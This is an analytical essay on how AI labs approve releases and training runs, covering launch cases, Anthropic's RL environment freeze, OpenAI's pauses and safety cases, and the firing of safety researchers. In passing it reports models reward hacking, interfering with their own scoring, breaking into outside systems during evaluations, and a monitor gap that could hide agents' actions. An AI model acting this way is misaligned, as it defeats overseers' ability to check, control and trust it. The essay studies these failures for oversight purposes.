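Two weeks after Galactica was taken offline, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview, made it free, and said the purpose was to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", much the same problem that had led to Galactica's removal. It also warned that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions and that its filter for unsafe content would miss some cases.

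ChatGPT's launch was so quiet that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise it had happened, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2023). Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later said the board had learned of it on Twitter. So the company's management and the team that built ChatGPT made the decision, and several people whose job was oversight had no chance to object.

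OpenAI had tested ChatGPT before release, trained it on human feedback to refuse inappropriate requests, and drawn on lessons from earlier models that customers were already using. But it badly underestimated the number of users, so even a careful review would have assumed a much smaller launch. When some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000, and it reached a million in five days.

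OpenAI defended the approach as "iterative deployment", meaning that it releases systems step by step and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. A good argument for this is that some problems appear only when ordinary people use a model for their own purposes. OpenAI asked specifically for reports of harm in everyday use and offered up to $500 in credits as a prize for feedback. But this meant that users were doing part of the safety testing, when most had come for help with homework or emails. An academic who ran an experiment on a million people would normally need approval from an ethics committee first.

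ChatGPT survived and Galactica didn't because OpenAI had listed ChatGPT's flaws in advance and had not offered it as a source of scientific knowledge. ChatGPT was also far more useful to far more people. By early 2026, 800 million people were using it, according to The Irish Times. A preview that grows like this should go back to the reviewers, and a lab could set the threshold beforehand, say at ten times the number of users it had planned for.

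### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google could have launched a similar chatbot earlier. In January 2020 it announced Meena, a conversational model that engineer Daniel De Freitas had worked on. Google published a paper but declined to release a public demo, citing unsolved safety and bias problems. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined the work, and Google later renamed the model LaMDA.

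The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had pressed Google to let the public use their chatbot. Executives refused repeatedly, and at least once told them that the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai asked them to stay, but they left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public the next year.

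In this case, the researchers who built the model wanted to release it, but their considerable strategic autonomy did not extend to releases, and the people who reviewed the model could refuse. Google's motives were probably mixed, as they were when it reviewed papers. A chatbot that invented facts would have embarrassed a company that sells advertising beside reliable search results, so a cautious executive could have refused the release without caring much about the public.

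The refusal also had limited reach because Google's standards did not apply to Character.AI. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the startup, its founders and Google, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to his death. The refusal did not last at Google either. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google released Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. The model may have improved enough by then to meet the old standard, but it seems at least as likely that Google had become willing to accept more risk.

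### The Bing test in India

The WizardLM researchers skipped a required review by accident, but a Microsoft product team appears to have skipped one deliberately, or at least without apologizing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024, in an article the NZ Herald also carried, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint safety board's approval first. The board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, he said, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

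Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft disputed it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The year before, Microsoft had said it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. The tests could have started with those models and used a different one by 2022.

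Later reporting supports Kokotajlo on the main point. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, lists the test among the things Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* cites a 2026 New Yorker investigation, according to which OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Madhyamam Online also reports that Microsoft has since confirmed it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

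OpenAI's directors were supposed to oversee the company, but they depended on its chief executive for news of the safety board. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about the Indian test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. A reviewer who sent decisions straight to the directors would have removed this dependence with little effort.

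### What six cases can show

| Release | Who decided | Check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Meta's research team, by Pineau's account | No guide to responsible use; no outside approval known | Demonstration withdrawn after three days |
| LLaMA | Meta | Application form and research licence | Weights leaked after a week |
| WizardLM-2 | Microsoft researchers | Missed a required toxicity test | Withdrawn within hours, but copies spread |
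| ChatGPT | OpenAI's management | Safety training and a filter; some safety staff unaware of the launch | A million users in five days |
| Google's chatbot | Google executives, who refused | Company standards for safety and fairness | The researchers left and launched their own |
| GPT-4 in Bing in India | Microsoft | Joint board's approval reportedly skipped | Wider launch went ahead |

The research label seems to have mattered for Galactica and ChatGPT, where the people launching the model expected and prepared for a small audience. WizardLM-2 is the clearest example of an academic habit interfering with a safety process, because the team published as soon as it was satisfied with the results. But the Indian test was unrelated to academic culture, involved a more capable model, and reached ordinary users who had not volunteered.

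The main difference between these cases is whether the people who wanted a launch could carry it out alone. The WizardLM researchers and Microsoft's search business could. De Freitas and Shazeer could not, although they were among Google's most valued researchers. A company can fix this without changing its culture, by making sure that a launch requires action by someone other than the people who want it.

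The six cases were included because they made the news, so we cannot use them to estimate how often research teams skip review or whether product teams skip it more often. A company might make 1,000 research releases and 100 product launches, with five of each missing a required test. If reporters found all ten, the two groups would look equally careless, even though the product teams missed the test ten times as often (5 percent of launches against 0.5 percent of research releases).

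Reporters are also unlikely to find all ten. Anyone can see a model that researchers have published for download, and the WizardLM team's mistake was public within hours. The Indian test took well over a year to become public, and only did so because a former employee was willing to talk. Cases in the news are therefore likely to make researchers look worse than product teams. The labs could settle the question by publishing how many releases of each kind they reviewed, refused and let through without the required checks.

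### Research under European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act exempts research in two main ways. It does not apply to a model or system that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A free product counts as on the market if a company supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

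Most of the releases above would probably fall outside these exemptions. OpenAI could hardly have claimed that a chatbot with a million users existed solely for science, even though it was free. A test like the one in India would count as real-world testing if it took place in Europe. LLaMA is harder to classify because Meta restricted it to researchers, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether a company's research licence makes a model's sole purpose scientific. The exemptions thus depend mainly on how people use a model, which is a better guide to risk than what the developer calls the release.

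California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to the developers of the largest models. It concerns catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The false science that Galactica generated would have fallen far short of that threshold. Developers have duties when they "deploy" a model, but giving it to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. This exemption makes sense when a safety institute tests a model for two weeks. A lab might also claim the exemption for a public preview whose stated purpose is feedback, although a court would probably not accept that for a product in general use.

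SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, *including* the risk that it circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies this duty narrowly. It writes in its framework that its processes apply to models it has released, and "in some cases internally" to the risk of a model circumventing oversight. The word "including" in the law suggests that the duty is wider and would cover, for instance, an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack.

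OpenAI wrote this framework to meet legal minimums. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, as the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks, and says its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. But a company can change a voluntary practice more freely than a legal duty. Under the legal framework, OpenAI may approve a model for further development, and for internal use "where applicable", if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI does not specify there which internal uses need that approval, so its own researchers may be able to work with a model before anyone has cleared it for use by others.

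## Who may start, change and stop a training run

Models have begun to cause trouble during training. On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access, which the company had meant to prevent. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

The labs' offers to academics in the 2010s did not cover training runs, and OpenAI's later safety rules focused on releases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with "High" capability to cause severe harm. It also required them during development only if the model had "Critical" capability. OpenAI did not place any model at the Critical level until the late summer of 2026, so the development requirement restricted no training runs for more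 than a year, although staff may have followed other internal rules.

### Who does what on a run

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives an unusually full account of how one company divides the work of a large RL run among many people. Each RL environment has an owner, who builds and repairs it. The environments used to train Anthropic's main models form a "production mix". Other teams monitor environment quality and maintain the software that all the environments share. An automated system reviews every environment before and during a run, and when it flags one, a person must decide whether the fault is real.

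Environment owners seem to have a good deal of autonomy, because somebody has to decide what the tasks contain and what earns a reward. Chemists have similar freedom when they design experiments, but a badly designed experiment mostly spoils the chemist's own results, while a badly designed environment changes a model that the whole company will use.

Anthropic has found that the faulty environments most responsible for model misbehavior are those in which a model can cheat and those it cannot solve without cheating. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model collects rewards without doing the task. In February 2026 staff saw signs of it during an RL run for Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that didn't mention one, a habit it had learned in environments that did. It was also adding excessive disclaimers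 to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and changed the environments.

Anthropic also tested how far such habits can spread. It trained a model on 80 of its own environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible, then put the model into simulated situations. The model attacked simulated computer systems, interfered with its own scoring, and was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several models Anthropic had already released, did not misbehave to the same degree.

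This is good evidence that faulty environments can do harm well beyond the tasks they contain. It is weaker evidence about ordinary runs, because Anthropic chose these 80 environments for their faults, and most environments in a production mix are sound. Still, it explains why an owner's judgement of her own environment is not enough, since the damage from a faulty one may show up somewhere she doesn't check.

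### Anthropic's April freeze

Anthropic had been building tools to catch bad behaviour in RL since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it noticed only late in training. It started with a few *classifiers*, programs that sort behaviour into types, and eventually reviewed every environment automatically. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments more quickly than ever, and "faster than our systems could vet them". A person had to decide what to do about every flag, and faults began to arrive faster than staff could deal with them.

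Such a backlog is hard to escape. Suppose, for illustration, that owners add 300 environments a week, the monitor flags 30 of them, and reviewers can settle 20 flags a week. The backlog grows by ten flags a week and reaches 120 after 12 weeks. A more sensitive monitor would only make it grow faster. If the owners stop adding environments, the reviewers can clear the backlog in six weeks, but it will start growing again when the owners resume, unless the company hires more reviewers or the owners make fewer mistakes.

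At about the same time, Anthropic also discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or punished models for their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before they act. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model might then learn to hide what it is really doing. Staff traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

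In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared software, and environment owners had to test and repair their work. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix. Each one had to be fixed and pass a new certification before it could enter another run. Rewards and environments must now also follow an agreed specification, which suggests that owners used to have more latitude.

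The 10 percent figure covers environments with any kind of fault, from openings for reward hacking to tasks that did not work. Some of the broken tasks may only have wasted compute, so the figure should not be read as the share of dangerous environments. It is still a high share of faulty environments for a system that already had an automated review.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed true flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training too long. It did not say whether any of these reviewers had built the environments they were clearing. This matters because a safety process has no oversight if owners can clear their own environments. If the reviewers came from another team, Anthropic had oversight and the reviewers made mistakes.

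Suppose that a production mix contains 2,000 environments, of which 200 are faulty, and the monitor flags 180 of the faulty ones. If reviewers accept all of those 180 flags, 20 faulty environments stay in training. If they wrongly dismiss 30 percent of them, another 54 stay in, for a total of 74.

| Faulty environments the monitor catches | True flags that reviewers dismiss | Faulty environments left in training |
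|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 | None | 20 |
| 180 of 200 | 30% | 74 |
| 200 of 200 | 30% | 60 |
| 180 of 200 | 15% | 47 |

In this example, halving the reviewers' errors does more good than making the monitor perfect. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also wants to work with environment owners to make the monitor more precise. That should help the reviewers too, because people who see many false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously. But owners want their environments used, so they are better placed to explain a flag than to decide whether to dismiss it.

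The freeze was a substantial use of authority over researchers because it stopped everyone's changes, including those of owners whose environments were fine. Anthropic imposed it several months before disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, so public embarrassment over those incidents cannot have been the reason. The same month, its security team began a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could go back.

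Anthropic stopped work again after the summer's incidents, pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a monitor that could block a model's actions. Most of the environments had resumed by the end of August, but some were still waiting for human review.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which also suspects that its investment in quality control prevented worse incidents. In its first account of the incidents, in July, the company called the break-ins closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, concluding that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and admitting that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The account of the freeze is unflattering enough to be credible, but outsiders have not confirmed it.

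### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first stop followed an incident in July, when its models, running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity evaluations, broke into some of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

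| Work that OpenAI stopped | How it resumed |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet (July) | Case by case, under new controls |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release (two weeks, announced in August) | Smaller-scale work first, under stricter controls |
| The largest planned RL run | On 28 August, once new requirements were in place |
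| Training and evaluation of the most capable models (11 days from 20 September) | On 1 October, with no internet access |

OpenAI's second reason for the August pause was preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cybersecurity capability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's policy committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Fortune, the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

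OpenAI had already restricted the internal use of a model, however. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew employees' access to a model for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI restored limited access once it had written new tests and added monitoring.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL training and on employees' use of frontier models, which it considered its riskiest activities. It had not applied that monitoring to every training run that used tools, or to all *inference* (running a model to produce output) with tools. Evaluations are a form of inference, so an evaluation that used tools could go unmonitored.

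After months of work on its defences, Anthropic concluded that it had also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some of the high-risk ones live, but generally it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Perhaps both companies overlooked evaluations because they thought of them as a precaution. But when a model is tested on whether it can carry out cyberattacks, it tries to carry them out, often without its usual safeguards.

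### From permission to stop to permission to continue

In OpenAI's August restart, research teams needed approval for jobs that had previously run unless someone objected. After the July stop, staff reviewed each affected job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes first. OpenAI did not name the people who made these decisions.

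OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new, more secure systems, which implies that some of this work had been waiting too. Alignment work aims to make a model behave as its developers intend and remain responsive to human control.

OpenAI also changed what happens when a monitor finds something. In its new system, detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI required the system for every use of Astra with tools.

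OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that it is dangerous.

The rule had two weaknesses. Researchers were among those who had to decide, although including safety and security staff in the discussion makes it harder for researchers to dismiss an alarm. The two half-hours can also add up to an hour, during which many copies of a fast model could do a lot. OpenAI has since added a central stop control, which IT之家 reports can halt further model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research job having its own way to shut down.

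These checks use a lot of resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. If a team runs a model on 1,000 chips, monitoring takes the equivalent of roughly 200 more. Researchers will notice the difference at a lab where compute is scarce. OpenAI also admitted that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

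Such an admission is some evidence that the pauses were real, because a pause that delayed no work would have had no drawback. OpenAI's leaders also complained that they had paused without knowing whether rival labs kept to comparable standards, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed by six weeks the *pretraining* of new frontier models, the early stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

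The pauses did not stop everything at once, and some lasted longer than the headlines suggested. When OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for resuming its most commercially important run before these, such as putting its security engineers on the biggest run first. But for a researcher with a small project, the new safety rules would have had much the same effect as the shortage of compute.

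### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed something closer to a permanent procedure. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries write *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The people who want to go ahead must state what could go wrong, what they have done about it and what evidence shows that this is enough.

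Developers can make a safety case before they release a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, writes that in other industries safety assurance usually begins at the start of development and continues until the system is retired.

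OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It is sensible to apply this requirement to continuing a run, because much of the evidence about a model appears only once its training is under way. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because models develop unexpected behaviour as they become more capable.

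IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* summarises a proposal under which several senior managers, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review a training run's safety case. Each of them could veto the run. The research managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would take this into account in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

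A separate veto for the head of safety is the most important of these proposals. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had only an advisory role in releases, and someone who can only recommend a halt has to persuade people who want the model. The other vetoes add less because they belong to people who run research, though those people may understand a technical risk better than anyone else.

Several vetoes also protect less than they appear to if all the reviewers read the same document. If three reviewers would each refuse an unsafe run half the time, and they judge independently, together they will block seven out of eight unsafe runs on average. But if all three miss a danger because the safety case leaves it out, the second and third reviewers add no protection.

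Tying a manager's performance review to safety could matter more in the long run. Google Brain's promotions rewarded scientific recognition instead. A research manager who is accountable for the safety case has a reason to start gathering evidence early, but also to play down an incident that would count against her, so someone else has to keep the records.

OpenAI's guidelines also call for records of the models' actions that nobody can alter afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, both AI systems and people should check the training data, and labs should set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested and stop work if it exceeds them. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, for the same reason that Anthropic tries not to train on it. If a model turns out to be misaligned,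 the lab should be able to find everywhere else it was used, such as to write data or grade answers for the next model.

The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. For Astra, OpenAI separately introduced a mandatory alignment test before most employees could use the model, which closes part of the gap between training and release.

OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. It is less definite about who carries out the review. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, which leaves open whether a run could go ahead without either.

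Outside opinion on the September proposal was mixed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the proposal might not be enough, but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried out all of it properly. Long is doubtful that safety engineers' methods work for highly capable AI at all, because applying them requires answers to unsolved scientific problems.

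Westover (2026) is more critical in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while everyone around them pressed for progress, and companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He also thinks a check on deployment comes too late, because a company can already do harm by building a model or failing to protect its discoveries from theft.

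Westover was writing about a scheme in which outside auditors judge whether a model is safe to deploy. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses his point about timing because it covers training runs, long before release. But his worry about approvals applies more strongly to it, because the reviewers are OpenAI's own executives. The best test of the procedure would be how often those executives refuse a run, which OpenAI has not published.

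OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that labs adopt common standards and prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. A careful lab would then fall less far behind its rivals, since they would have to wait as well. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's leaders did not say how anyone would enforce the limits. Britain's AI Security Institute also wants to help develop common practice, but wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

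### What outsiders could learn about July

The July incident ought to be the best source on who approves risky work at OpenAI, because outsiders investigated it. Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They read more than a thousand records of *agents*, models that carry out long tasks on their own, and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

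However, Wijk and colleagues were there to study the models rather than OpenAI's management. Their remit did not include assessing OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for repairs, or checking the claims in its separate report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. Their report therefore doesn't establish who approved the evaluation, who was responsible for watching it or whether anyone had objected.

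One of their findings is relevant to the preparation. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The outside developers who wrote the test had not noticed that some tasks had no solution, which can be hard to tell. Anthropic says this kind of fault does the most to encourage misbehaviour in training. Here it occurred in an evaluation, with tens of thousands of agents running at once, so a certification that covered only training environments would have missed it.

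The incident also shows that the power to stop a run is of little use if nobody knows that something is wrong. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would presumably have to cover managers' decisions as well as the models' behaviour.

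Later reviews have gone somewhat further. In a pilot study, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal safeguards and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

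Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to its records and staff for eight weeks. Outsiders may be useful because Anthropic's first search of its own records was incomplete. In July, it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, including RL environments, and found nothing else as serious.

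### A culture of autonomy, or checks that fell behind

Much of this looks like the result of checks that grew more slowly than the work. Anthropic reviewed every environment until their number overwhelmed the review. OpenAI monitored the runs it considered most dangerous, but less prominent work later became dangerous too. The AI Security Institute writes that, across the industry, rapid progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems, especially now that risks appear during development. The work itself is also getting harder to check. Anthropic says that monitoring RL and reducing reward hacking become more difficult as models advance.

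Several details also fit a culture of autonomy. Anthropic imposed its common specification only after its environments had multiplied. In August it was still building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. OpenAI's new stop control suggests that shutting down a job once depended at least partly on the team that ran it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 2027 for central records of all the company's critical AI development. Until it has them, someone outside a team may struggle to find out what the team has changed.

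A laboratory run by professors would look much like this, with each group running its own equipment and a central office trying to keep track, but so would almost any company that had grown very fast, whatever its staff thought about academic freedom. Neither company has described a research team that refused to stop. When their leaders ordered a freeze or a pause, work seems to have stopped, and the safety offices at many universities could not count on that. Researchers had considerable freedom in how they built and ran things, but apparently only as long as management allowed it.

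The dismissed flags could help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic's reviewers dismissed 10 percent of true flags in quiet weeks and 40 percent in busy ones, overwork would be the likely cause. If owners cleared their own environments far more readily than other reviewers did, in both quiet and busy weeks, the company had given its researchers too much say over their own work. Anthropic presumably has the records to find out, and it could publish the rates without revealing anything about the environments.

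## Outside collaboration and dissent as a check on the lab

University scientists share unfinished work with colleagues elsewhere and publicly disagree with their own institutions. Researchers in AI labs still do both to some degree, which can alert people to problems that management had not chosen to tell them about.

Neither habit amounts to oversight by itself, because outsiders who learn of a dangerous training run cannot stop it. They can only inform people with more power, such as the company's directors, its customers or a government. Sometimes this has an effect. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, was shaken by METR's August 2026 report on OpenAI's July incident, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Days later he resigned and warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman then endorsed "pacing"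 the most advanced research. The report may not have caused all of this, but without it the public would have known much less about what OpenAI's models had done.

How much outsiders can learn depends on their access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that METR's predecessor, which tested GPT-4 before its launch, said a reliable judgement would require experimenting on the final version and doing its own training on the model. Access had improved by early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

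Outsiders also need time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave the investigators of the July incident only two days on site. They had so many records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. An employee who knows where to look can save outsiders much of this work, if the company lets her talk to them.

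### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' chains of thought. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the three had experience working with people from other companies.

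In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model architectures that would reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told the Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, he had shared it with him, without company secrets.

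Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July incident, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the records. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app. Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to keep the investigators away from its intellectual property, and Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous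 meetings and fired them.

Each of them said they had heard a different reason, in posts and statements reported by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), and by Financial Express and Mint.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody said what he had done wrong |
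| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He leaked nothing |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* noted that OpenAI was not more specific. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so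 it is unclear what OpenAI did object to.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and suggested watching for clear rules.

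### What the rules were, and what remains unproven

OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers describe something closer to academic custom, in which colleagues use their judgement and check with a manager when unsure. In the letter, they wrote that Balesni had consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and acted "within the company's norms as they stood at the time". They added that OpenAI was still writing its procedures for the July investigation while Korbak was working on it. Korbak defended disappearing messages as basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

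When something unprecedented happens, custom lets people start work before anyone has drafted a policy. But managers can decide afterwards that an employee misunderstood the custom, and she then has no document to point to.

No public evidence shows that any of the three gave away confidential information. All three deny it, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. The researchers haven't proved their case either. Outsiders have not seen the messages, some of which may no longer exist. Balesni's permission to speak with Greenblatt may also have covered less than he thought.

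OpenAI's motive is equally uncertain. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' thoughts. The timing is consistent with his suspicion, but also with an honest leak investigation. The leaked story was about the same subject, so investigators would naturally have started with the people who discussed it most with outsiders.

OpenAI had already fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. By Aschenbrenner's account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major incident. OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it and later fired him over a different document, which he says contained nothing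 confidential and which he says he shared in line with company norms. He also says OpenAI told him it would not have fired him without the memo. This is only his account, but it is specific enough for OpenAI to rebut.

OpenAI could clear up part of the 2026 dispute, without discussing anyone's employment, by publishing the policy on outside contacts that applied in August, along with the date staff received it.

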